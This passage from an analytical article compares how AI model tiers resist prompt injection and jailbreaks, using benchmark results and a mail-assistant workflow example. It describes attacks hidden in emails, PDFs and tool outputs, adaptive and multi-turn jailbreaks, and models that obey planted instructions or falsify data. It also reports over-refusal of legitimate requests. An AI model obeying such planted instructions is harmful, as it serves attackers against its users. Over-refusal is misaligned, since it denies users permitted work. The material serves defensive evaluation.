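| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 42.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.2% | 18.5% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17.6% | 15.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 13.8% |

GPT-5 followed planted instructions about three times as often as GPT-5-Nano, the smallest model of its generation. Nguyen and colleagues found in its runs that it often treated instructions in files and tool outputs as legitimate prerequisites for the job. It carried them out and then finished the user's task, so it had both a high attack success rate and the highest completion rate. In the mail assistant, an email might say that the supplier's bank details must be updated before its invoice can be paid. A model that behaved like GPT-5 would update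 the details and pay the invoice, and the user would see a completed task.

GPT-5-Nano rarely tried to obey the attacker, according to the judge, which also counted failed attempts. Its low rate is therefore hard to attribute to inability, even though it completed far fewer tasks. Llama 3.2 3B is a better example of inability. It completed only 13.8% of the users' tasks, yet the judge found that it followed the attacker in 29.9% of runs. The programs found evidence of the attacker's intended result in only 16.2%, so the model's limited ability sometimes made attacks fail even when it followed the attacker's instructions.

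From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the attack success rate fell by half when scored by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, but by only about a quarter when scored by the programs. The judge tended to miss compromises when the researchers compared it with human reviewers, so the smaller improvement deserves at least as much weight.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's 3.2%, the best score in the table, is misleading because the model often ran out of budget. The researchers gave each task a fixed budget of between $1 and $3 and stopped the run when the model had spent it. A model that stops early has fewer chances to read a planted instruction or act on it, so Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading Sonnet's score as robustness. Any test that gives every tier the same budget has this problem, because a more expensive model gets fewer steps for the money. Even without attacks, Sonnet completed fewer tasks than the cheaper Haiku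 4.5 (62.5% against 75.0%), and the programs found more successful attacks on Sonnet than on Haiku.

Across models, attack success correlated at −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The accompanying plot covers 16 of the 19 models, and the three it omits include GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. With 16 models, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong almost 30% of the time, so the result is about as weak as the one from the competition. The two results agree in direction, but pooling them as though all the models were independent still gives a p-value of about 0.15.

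Larger models weren't consistently more resistant either. The larger of two Llama models was more resistant, as was the larger of two Gemma models, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was less resistant than the 14-billion-parameter version.

### The same attacks in another harness

Nguyen and colleagues also took combinations of task and attack that had succeeded in their own harness and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two coding agents that people use in practice. Only 102 of 456 replays (22.4%) succeeded, and the rate ranged from 9.3% for GPT-5-Nano to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models most vulnerable in the first harness weren't always those whose failures carried over most often, so a ranking from one harness may not hold in another.

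The replays don't show that the commercial harnesses block 78% of attacks. The researchers replayed only attacks that had already worked, and some of those would have failed on a second try even in the original harness. In the competition, attacks often failed when the organisers reran them against the same model. The replays also left out attacks that work only in a commercial harness.

For at least one model, a loss of ability may explain part of the fall in attack success. GPT-4o-mini completed the user's task in only 20.5% of its replays in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, compared with 62.6% of its attacked runs in the main benchmark. The tasks differed, but a model that struggles this much with its tools will also struggle to carry out an attacker's instructions. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 is more reassuring, because it completed 56.0% of tasks in Claude Code, slightly more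 than in the main benchmark, while only 28.0% of the earlier attacks succeeded. Both figures come from just 25 replays.

### Small changes to the answer

Most of these tests measure whether an agent performs an unwanted action. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested subtler attacker goals. In its example, a user asks for an announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m., and the attacker wants the announcement to say 11 a.m. but otherwise be correct. The paper tested seven models, with three attempts per sample.

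Every model was more vulnerable to these attacks than to attacks with a fixed, unrelated goal. On language tasks such as answering questions and summarising, the success rate was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher when the attacker wanted an incorrect answer, and 1.7 to 17.3 points higher when the attacker wanted a harmful one. The models ranked differently on these two goals, so the model that is best at refusing to forward bank statements may not be the best at reporting an invoice's due date correctly when an email tries to change it.

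*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found similarly uneven resistance among models that write compliance records from documents. Planted instructions succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against GPT-4o and between 84% and 90% against three small open-weight models. Sonnet 5 followed at most 5% of the instructions to override its task, break the required format, leak data or suppress information, so most of its failures must have come from other kinds of attack. GPT-4o followed every instruction to falsify information. Sonnet 5 is a 2026 model and the others are much older, so the comparison can't show how much of Sonnet's advantage comes from its tier.

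*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Wharton School, tested models as graders. Grading resembles the mail assistant's reading step because the model only reports on a text and other people act on the report. The researchers hid instructions to award full marks inside 72 student papers and 72 professional research papers, and ran about 40,000 grading trials. The hidden instructions barely changed the scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but raised those from GPT-4o mini by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

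Gemini 3 Pro was the exception among the newer models. A long instruction planted at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper raised the scores it gave by more than 10 points, although the same text at the end had no effect. Gemini 3 Pro was a flagship, so this is another case of a highly capable model lacking the resistance that other developers' models had. However, the attacks were simple, and the small model was also the oldest, so its poor result may be due as much to age as to size.

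The models almost never mentioned the hidden instructions, even when they resisted them. The newer models mentioned them in 1.4% of trials, and Opus 4.5 in 0.1%. A builder who uses a resistant model for reading may therefore get accurate notes but no warning of an attack on the company.

### Errors with no attacker

Some tests of "robustness" don't involve attacks. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) removed necessary information from agents' inputs, added irrelevant information or inserted errors, such as a wrong description of a tool. None of these changes was meant to make the agent serve another person's goal, so the results don't measure resistance to injection. They still belong in a comparison of tiers because agents encounter faulty information far more often than hostile information.

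Ten models each worked on 25 tasks from both of two benchmarks, with twelve kinds of disturbance. On average, they lost 21.8% of their score on one benchmark and 26.4% on the other. More capable models tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. The models' order on one benchmark barely predicted their order on the other.

DeepSeek's two tiers, V4 Pro and V4 Flash, were one point apart on a general capability index. On undisturbed professional tasks, the cheaper Flash did slightly better, scoring 88.0 against Pro's 84.0. When disturbances were added to the same tasks, Pro's score fell 4.4% to 80.3, while Flash's fell 46.6% to 47.0. A builder who had compared the two only on the undisturbed tasks would have picked Flash. On a second benchmark, which tests the use of many software tools, the two lost nearly the same share of their scores.

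Xu and colleagues then read all 30 runs in which Flash had succeeded on the clean task and failed on the disturbed one. In 27 of them, the model never flagged a possible problem. The most common failure, in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and carry it into the final result. An attacker who can get a false bank account into the mail assistant's notes could exploit the same failure without giving the model any instructions.

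### Newer models under stronger attack

Two comparisons from November 2026 include more recent models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon withstood a strong adaptive attacker in 66% of 100 scenarios, while Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each withstood it in 1%, despite their high scores on capability benchmarks. Three successive releases of Gemini Flash withstood it in 1%, 6% and 10%. The researchers work for Google DeepMind, so this isn't an independent test, but a company has little reason to exaggerate how often attackers beat its own flagship. They also say that recent Gemini models fail on under 1% of the attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, so a nearly perfect score on known attacks is weak evidence that a model will withstand adaptive ones.

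Kimi K3 looked much better in *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), which tested personal agents against social engineering. Attacks succeeded against it 14.3% of the time, compared with 11.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 34.8% for GLM 5.3 Flash. The two tests used different attackers and goals. Kurakin and colleagues asked for harmless, unrelated actions, so a model couldn't rely on recognising danger and had to notice that the request came from the wrong source. Kimi K3 may therefore be fairly good at recognising scams but very bad at ignoring harmless instructions in tool results.

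### Whether training explains both patterns

Higher tiers often resist attacks better than lower tiers from the same developer, but these studies found that capability predicts very little about resistance across developers. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true.

| Developer | Tier | Capability score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 60 | 3% |
| A | Medium | 70 | 2% |
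| A | Large | 80 | 1% |
| B | Small | 70 | 9% |
| B | Medium | 80 | 8% |
| B | Large | 90 | 7% |

At each developer, every step up in capability lowers the attack success rate by one point. But across all six models, the correlation between capability and attack success is +0.28, so the more capable models look slightly more vulnerable. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, occurs because developer B has more capable models but worse training against injection. A weak correlation across 13 or 16 models from many developers is therefore compatible with a real advantage for higher tiers within each developer's range.

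Higher-tier models don't always resist attacks better than lower-tier models in the same family. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-5-Nano, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than the cheaper Flash-Lite. Where a higher tier does resist better, its capability may not be the cause, since a developer can also give its flagship more training against attacks, and outsiders usually can't tell which made the difference.

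The best evidence on this point comes from models that differ only in their training. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama models with extra training against prompt injection. Nguyen and colleagues compared two sizes of it with the original models on the same tasks and attacks.

| Model size | Attack success, original | Attack success, with extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 25.8% | 11.5% |
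| 70 billion parameters | 29.6% | 7.8% |

Without the extra training, the larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. The training helped both and seems to have helped the larger one more, although the gap between the two trained models is small enough to be chance. If the pattern is real, capability gives little protection by itself but helps a model benefit more from training against injection. That would explain most of the results above, and it would mean that tiers matter most at developers that train heavily for resistance.

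That training also has limits. In Gong and colleagues' tests, attacks with a fixed goal succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign 3.2% of the time, but attacks that sought a plausible wrong answer succeeded 36.7% of the time. The 2,679 attacks used in the transfer test also included 217 that had succeeded against this model in the competition, nearly five times the number included for Opus 4.5.

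For a builder choosing between vendors, a developer's record against injection is therefore more useful than its models' general benchmark scores. Tier is a reasonable second consideration when choosing among one developer's models. To separate the effects of capability and training, a developer would have to give every tier the same training and attack each one with equal effort, which none of these outside studies could do.

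## Jailbreak resistance across tiers

Training against prompt injection teaches a model to ignore instructions from the wrong source. This has limited use against jailbreaks, because those instructions come from the user, whom the model is supposed to follow. The model has to judge whether the request is harmful, and the user can disguise a harmful request.

An injection usually harms the agent's own user, while a jailbreak usually harms outsiders. The user benefits from a stronger model if it resists injection better, but someone attempting a jailbreak wants the most capable model they can break. A higher-tier model can therefore be more dangerous even if it is harder to jailbreak, because it gives the attacker better help when a jailbreak succeeds.

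OpenAI's September results for GPT-6 show how much better a stronger model's help can be. In a test of writing working exploits for recently disclosed software flaws, Astra succeeded in up to 31.5% of cases, Sol in up to 5.5%, and Luna in none. But using a cheap model limits the damage only when the harmful task is difficult. Luna could presumably write a fraudulent email asking customers for their passwords about as well as Astra could.

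Exposure to jailbreaks depends on who can talk to the model. In the mail assistant, only employees can use the chat, and the reading step takes no requests from users. A support assistant on a public website takes requests from anyone.

### A test that gets harder with every attempt

In OpenAI's main jailbreak test, attackers adapt over a conversation. The attacker gets a limited number of attempts, and the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. OpenAI calls the result the worst-case defender success rate. It tests the model alone, without the classifiers that protect its products.

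As with injection, small failure rates add up over repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, a model that resists 99% of them would have a 90% chance of resisting 10 in a row, but only a 37% chance of resisting 100.

Grader errors accumulate in the same way. If the grader wrongly marked one harmless answer in 200 as harmful, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still score only about 61% with a budget of 100. OpenAI therefore expects scores to vary more at high budgets, where both the model and the grader have to be right every time.

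In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on this test as GPT-5.5. It called the results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still revising the test and expected the comparison to change. OpenAI repeated the warning in August, when it found the new versions of Sol and Luna comparable to their recent predecessors. These results are a reason to doubt that GPT-5.6 brought a large improvement, but they're too uncertain to use for ranking its tiers.

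The September results are more encouraging. OpenAI reports that all three GPT-6 models did better than earlier ones, and that Astra and Sol were the most robust. OpenAI kept the attackers in this test out of Astra's training, and they were quite different from the ones used in training. So Astra has probably learned something more general than how to recognise familiar attacks.

Tests that allow only one message can miss much of the risk. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley et al., 2025) tested eight open-weight models with automated jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attacks over several turns succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time, depending on the model, two to ten times the single-message rate. The tests are a year old and mix two kinds of attack, but the gap is large enough that a builder whose users can hold long conversations shouldn't rely on a single-message score.

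### The GPT-6 tiers under the same jailbreaks

OpenAI also has a static test made up of prompts that attacker models wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The table gives the share of these prompts on which each model refused to give unsafe help, again without production safeguards.

| Subject of the request | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% | 5.8% |
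| Biology, severe | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% | 10.3% |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% | 21.6% |
| Violence, severe | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 48.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% | 59.0% |

The last column exaggerates the progress between generations because the attackers had practised on earlier models, which were therefore bound to do badly. OpenAI warns that those models' scores don't represent ordinary use. The first three columns are a much fairer comparison because the models belong to one generation, had the same types of training and faced the same prompts.

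Astra, the flagship, did best in every category. On severe biology requests it failed 1.8% of the time, compared with 18.7% for Sol and 27.0% for Luna. This is some of the clearest published evidence that a higher tier can be harder to jailbreak. However, the prompts are static, and an attacker who tailored prompts to Astra would probably succeed more than 1.8% of the time.

The order of the two cheaper models is less consistent. They were practically tied on severe violence, and Luna beat Sol on cybersecurity by a margin that chance would not easily explain. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

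These differences almost disappear on less adversarial requests. OpenAI has a separate biology test with prompts from synthetic data, human testing and real use. On its severe requests, Astra and Sol both responded safely 99.8% of the time and Luna 98.5%. Luna's score is about 25 percentage points lower on the jailbreak prompts than on this test, while Astra's is less than two points lower. A builder who tries a few plainly dangerous questions on each tier will probably see every model refuse, and may wrongly conclude that the cheapest is as hard to jailbreak as the flagship.

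The same biology test measures how often models answer harmless questions. Astra answered 97.8% of them, Sol 96.4% and Luna 95.8%, compared with 98.9% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. The newer models are safer on this test, but they also refuse more harmless questions, and Luna refuses them nearly four times as often as its predecessor.

### When a user asks an agent to do harm

Harmful requests are more dangerous with agents because agents can carry them out as well as describe how to do it. Anthropic gives its models openly malicious tasks in coding and computer use and counts how often they refuse. This measures how willing a model is to help before anyone tries to jailbreak it. The table gives results from Anthropic's July card for Opus 5.

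| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, malicious requests refused | 89.00% | 92.37% |
| Coding, legitimate requests completed | 99.82% | 91.55% |
| Computer use, malicious requests refused | 93.75% | 84.68% |

The cheaper Sonnet 5 looks slightly safer in the first row, but the second row shows that it leaves far more legitimate requests undone. Suppose a coding service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. At these rates, Opus 5 would fail to refuse 11 malicious requests and leave about 18 legitimate ones undone. Sonnet 5 would fail to refuse about 8 malicious requests and leave about 837 legitimate ones undone. Choosing Sonnet would therefore stop three or four more malicious requests but leave over 800 more legitimate ones undone.

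The example assumes that ordinary requests resemble the legitimate ones in the test, which isn't quite realistic. Anthropic's legitimate cases are borderline, such as security work that resembles an attack, so a service that mostly fixes website layouts would see far fewer wrongful refusals. The test may be more representative for a company that sells security tools. When it released Sonnet 5, Anthropic had already reported that the model refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often.

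The refusal rate on malicious requests doesn't by itself show which model has better judgement, because a developer can raise it by making the model more suspicious of all requests. A model shows better judgement only if it refuses more malicious requests without refusing more legitimate ones, or helps with more legitimate requests without helping more attackers. By that standard, neither Opus 5 nor Sonnet 5 is clearly better in coding, although most builders would prefer Opus 5's balance.

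In computer use, the order reverses. Sonnet 5 failed to refuse 15.3% of malicious tasks and Opus 5 only 6.3%. An earlier generation shows a similar pattern. In CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 88.39% of malicious computer-use tasks, Sonnet 4.5 86.08% and Haiku 4.5 77.68%, all without added safeguards, so Haiku failed to refuse almost twice as often as Opus. These figures come from a secondary source, cover models about a year old and don't include legitimate tasks, but they suggest that a builder should test the smallest tier before letting the public give instructions to a computer-use agent that runs on it.

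A newer release doesn't always refuse more. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5, its September model, helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model it evaluated, and refused malicious requests least often. Dual-use tasks could serve either defence or attack. In longer conversations, the model handled questions about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. The weaker results would matter to someone building a marketing or investigation tool, but an overall harmlessness score would not show them.

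Safety instructions from the builder can also help. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the company's chat product, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. Workflows normally use the API, so if the builder writes no safety instructions, the model may comply with more harmful requests than it did in the chat product.

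### How attacker and target strength interact

Two older studies may explain why resistance differs by tier. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2025) compared models of many sizes from several families, varying how much computation the attacker used and how much training the models received against attacks. Without safety training, larger models weren't consistently more robust. Larger models learned more from each example when trained against attacks, but training them also took more computation.

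Giving the attacker more computation steadily raised the success rate, including against trained models. In every model studied, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did. However, the trend suggested that large, well-trained models might eventually give defenders the advantage. Most of the tasks involved classifying text, such as identifying spam, so the results are better evidence of the general relationship than of how often a modern assistant will help a criminal.

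Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues studied conversations more directly in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025). They had language models play human attackers and tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers used the gap between the two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to predict how often attacks on a given target would succeed. Attackers that scored higher on the test's social science questions also tended to succeed more often, which makes sense if jailbreaking is partly persuasion.

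Their result implies that a model's resistance to jailbreaks is not fixed. If a company keeps the same cheap model for a year, the model will probably become easier to jailbreak, because attackers can rent or download stronger models to use against it. The study covers older models, and MMLU-Pro is a crude measure of the skills involved. Targets with equal scores can also differ greatly in resistance because of their safety training.

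The GPT-6 results fit both studies reasonably well. OpenAI gave all three tiers the same types of training against attacks, and the most capable tier resisted best, as Howe and colleagues' finding about larger models would suggest. However, Luna scored higher than Sol on cybersecurity, perhaps because Luna tends to refuse.

Developers now also use large amounts of computing power to attack their own models. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor to search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without redesign. A similar search before Astra's release found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. The company still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make them slow and costly to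 find.

Large automated tests need a strict definition of success, because a model may appear to comply and then give vague or useless advice. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful goals. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The same judges scored every model, which avoids one of the problems with comparing scores from separate laboratories. But the study covers only the top two tiers of Anthropic's range, so a builder can't use it to decide whether Haiku or Sonnet is safe to offer to the public.

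### Safeguards that depend on the tier

Most of these tests measure the model alone, whereas a real attacker also has to get past the developer's safeguards. OpenAI says it greatly strengthened the safeguards around the model for GPT-5.6, and put more work into the model's own refusals for Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate of 5.8% on high-risk biology jailbreaks therefore doesn't mean that the finished product gave dangerous answers to the other 94.2%.

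Safeguards differ by tier. OpenAI serves GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra with activation classifiers, which monitor patterns inside the model while it writes. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. OpenAI's description of these classifiers doesn't list GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-6 Sol and Luna have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, so GPT-6 Luna presumably lacks the classifiers too. All tiers have a system that scans conversations for dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity content.

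OpenAI says it adapts its safeguards to each model's capabilities. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent catastrophic harm, because Luna is much less useful for developing exploits. But the tier with the weakest overall jailbreak results also has fewer safeguards, and a builder might assume that all of a vendor's models have the same protection. The specialised classifiers may not help with ordinary fraud on any tier, so the model's own refusal may be the main defence in the case of the fraudulent customer email.

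OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can apply stricter refusals to users flagged as potentially high risk, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). If one employee's conduct gets a customer's account flagged, colleagues doing legitimate security work on that account could see more refusals too. Customers can attach an identifier for each end user, which helps OpenAI act against one person without affecting the rest.

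Anthropic has gradually extended its strictest protections to cheaper models. It first built extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards for the Fable tier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that Opus 5.5 comes with the safeguards developed for the company's most capable models. Constantin's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5, released a week later, was the first Sonnet with the cybersecurity limits. Sonnet 5.5 also received safeguards against distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Builders who chose a lower tier to avoid blocked requests can expect that advantage to shrink as the cheaper models catch up with older flagships.

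Stricter safeguards have the same drawbacks as stricter models. Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks for Opus 5.5 while it works to reduce false alarms. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledged that they can hinder harmless users.

Outside testers have found that safeguards have improved but still don't block everything. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about half as many harmful requests got through. But Astra also refused more harmless requests, 4.7% compared with Sol's 1%. Four private companies also attacked Astra's safeguards with more access than ordinary customers have,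 and OpenAI reports that none found a jailbreak that met its criteria for severity.

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). But its experts needed more than seven hours to find one for biological misuse in one model, compared with 10 minutes in a model released six months earlier. Seven hours of expert work will deter a casual troublemaker but not a determined group, and once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it without the same effort.

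### Whether one kind of resistance predicts the other

Some results suggest that models that resist jailbreaks better also tend to resist injection better. Astra did much better on both than GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the Claude 4.5 models, Haiku refused the fewest malicious computer-use tasks and was the most vulnerable to injection in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, while Opus did best on both. Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on both in computer use, and Sonnet 5 did slightly better on both in coding. The differences in injection, however, were small enough to be due to chance.

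A common cause would explain this. A developer that uses adversarial training against jailbreaks often uses it against indirect prompt injection too, and a model that can detect a false pretext from its user may also detect one in an email.

But resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to injection have not always changed together. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted injection far better than earlier OpenAI models on OpenAI's own tests, while its resistance to jailbreaks stayed about the same as GPT-5.5's. The difference is even clearer in Opus 5.5, which refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison but matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test the company reported. Its refusals alone would have suggested that it was a poor choice for reading hostile email.

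Jailbreak resistance is at best a weak predictor of injection resistance, and it's least reliable when a developer has recently changed its training for only one of them. A builder should look for a separate result on each attack the workflow is exposed to, including instructions in pasted text, which Opus 5.5 resists less well than its predecessors.

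## Choosing a model for each step of a workflow

The mail assistant's three steps process different text and can take different actions, so the same weakness does more harm at one step than at another. A model that treats a false email as true can do far more damage if it can make payments than if it only takes notes.

| Step | Outside text it sees | What it can do | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
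| Reading | Every email in full | Write notes | Sender, request and deadline |
| Planning | Whatever survives in the notes | Choose actions | A plan |
| Acting | Names and amounts in the plan, plus any email it reopens | Send, pay, delete | Messages and payments |

The reading step can pass on a planted instruction, repeat a lie, or leave a message out. A stronger model is most likely to help with planted instructions, because they look out of place. If an email gives a false due date in an ordinary sentence, even a strong model may have no sign that the date is wrong. Omissions are the hardest to recover from, because the later steps never receive the original message.

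The planning step receives outside text only second-hand, through notes, but it has the most rules to follow. If it also receives employees' chat messages, it is exposed to jailbreaks and direct injection too. A stronger model could keep the plan from ignoring a payment limit or treating a sentence in the notes as an instruction.

The acting step should need the least judgement. A short program could pay an approved invoice to the account on file without any model. But a model that writes a reply may have to reopen the original email, and it would then be reading a stranger's text while able to send messages and make payments.

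OpenAI looks for that combination when it analyses ChatGPT's defences. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The reading step has a source but no sink, and the builder has to keep sources away from the acting step, which has a sink.

### How risks combine

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the reading step copies a planted instruction into its notes 20% of the time. When it does, the planning step puts the instruction into the plan 10% of the time, and when that happens, the acting step carries it out 50% of the time. The attack has to pass all three, so the probabilities multiply:

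0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.01, or 1%.

The overall rate falls to 0.1% with either a better reader that copies the instruction only 2% of the time or a better planner that accepts it 1% of the time.

The second and third probabilities are hard to take from published tests because they are conditional. The planner receives only the attacks that have already worked on the reader, which may be unusually effective. If both steps run on the same model, an email that worked on the reader may well work on the planner. If the planner accepts 60% of such instructions instead of 10%, the total is 6%. A cheap planner behind a strong reader has a similar problem, since Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that beat strong models usually work on weaker ones too. The dependence can also help the defender, because a reader that condenses an email to one line may remove whatever made the attack work.

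The arithmetic changes if every step reads outside text and has a dangerous tool. Suppose an attacker can hijack the steps with probabilities of 20%, 1% and 1%. If these are independent, the chance that at least one gives way is

1 − (0.80 × 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.216, or 21.6%.

Making the two better steps perfect would only reduce this to 20%, while bringing the weak step down to 1% would reduce it to 3.0%. In this arrangement, most of the risk comes from the weakest step, so using a flagship model elsewhere in the workflow barely reduces it.

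A builder can accidentally turn the first arrangement into the second by adding a convenient feature. Letting the reading step open links is enough, because a web address can carry private data out of the company.

### Where the attack stops

*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) recorded how far each attack got, whereas most tests record only whether it succeeded. Every planted instruction contained a unique random code, and a program looked for that code in the text the agent received (exposed), in what it wrote to shared memory (persisted), in what a second agent read from that memory (relayed), and in outgoing tool calls (executed). The study covers 950 runs with five models in March and April 2026. Of these, 764 used text, including 256 with no attack, and 186 used other material, mainly PDF files.

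In one scenario that closely resembles the handover from reading to acting, a first agent reads a hostile web page and saves a summary, and a second agent reads the summary and emails a report.

| Model | Runs | Code reached shared memory | Code reached an outgoing message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
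| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Every model received the planted text in every run. Both Claude models left it out of the summary, and GPT-5-mini left it out in 17 of 20 runs. Once the code was in shared memory, no later step blocked it. Zero successful attacks in 20 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%.

Wang calls injection "a pipeline-stage problem, not a model-capability problem", but the table only partly supports this. All five models faced the same attack at the same stage, and the share that got through ranged from none to all, so the choice of model at that stage decided the outcome. In the discussion section, Wang describes model choice as the highest-leverage safety decision, but in the abstract he ranks the position of the step that writes to memory first. The two statements are compatible if Wang means that the model that writes for the others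 should be chosen most carefully.

The evidence that more capable models are no more resistant is a little better. Claude Haiku did as well against planted instructions as the more expensive Claude Sonnet. But the instructions were undisguised, so the test was too easy to reveal a difference between the two.

Wang tested whether a model's position in the workflow matters by running pairs of different models on a hostile PDF, three times per pair. When Claude Haiku wrote the notes and GPT-4o-mini acted on them, the code never reached memory. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the notes and Haiku acted on them, the code reached an outgoing message in two of three runs. Wang suggests that Claude filters hostile text when it writes but not when it reads another agent's notes.

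Three runs can't establish that, as Wang acknowledges, and another part of the study is evidence against it. In a separate scenario, the planted instruction was already in memory when the agent started work. Haiku and Sonnet read it there in 40 runs and never obeyed. DeepSeek also never obeyed it in 24 runs, yet passed the code on in all three runs when it worked from GPT-4o-mini's notes. Perhaps an instruction looks more trustworthy once another agent has rewritten it as part of a summary. The measure may also be too broad, since it counts the code in any outgoing message, and Haiku may only have copied it into the legitimate report.

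Checking for the code can also miss an attack. A note that reads "the supplier has changed its bank account" contains no code, so the test would count a summary that repeats this claim as clean. For the mail assistant, Wang's results are therefore better evidence about copied instructions than about false facts.

Wang also tested defences, which often failed because they checked the wrong place. One used a second model to inspect the agent's outgoing queries, but the attack arrived in the incoming results. A keyword filter on memory writes stopped every attack in the PDF tests, but not the text attacks on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. In the PDF tests, text invisible to people was at least as effective as visible text, so an employee can't rule out an attack by looking at an invoice.

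When an attack succeeded, the agent usually still completed the user's task. It sent the proper report and then a second message to the attacker, so checking only that the report had arrived would have missed the theft. Compromised GPT-4o-mini runs made 1.26 sending calls on average, compared with 0.57 in clean runs. A harness could catch some of these attacks by comparing the number of messages or payments with the number in the plan.

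Wang's exact totals may be unreliable, because Wang checked 22 successful text attacks by hand but the results by scenario add up to 49. All the runs also involved the same kind of job, summarising a document and emailing the result.

### How early the planted text appears

An agent can also avoid an attack by finishing its task before it reaches the planted text. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 20 office tasks that each needed three tool calls. The agent ran each task five times, with the instruction planted in the result of a different call each time, from the first to the fifth.

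| Call that returned the planted text | Runs | Runs that reached it | Runs that obeyed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Second | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| Third | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| Fourth | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth | 20 | 1 | 0 |

Attack success fell from 60% at the first call to 20% at the second, mostly because some agents had already finished before reaching the injected text. Among the runs that reached it, the model followed the injected instructions 67% of the time at the first call and 57% at the second. That share fell to 29% at the third call, but seven runs are too few to tell whether the model had become more resistant.

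The study's 460 trials also include the same experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, which never obeyed the planted instruction at any position, partly because it made fewer tool calls and so encountered the instruction less often. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini's failure rate at the first call ranged from 25% to 75% depending on the instruction's wording, but with 20 runs per wording, none of the differences was statistically significant.

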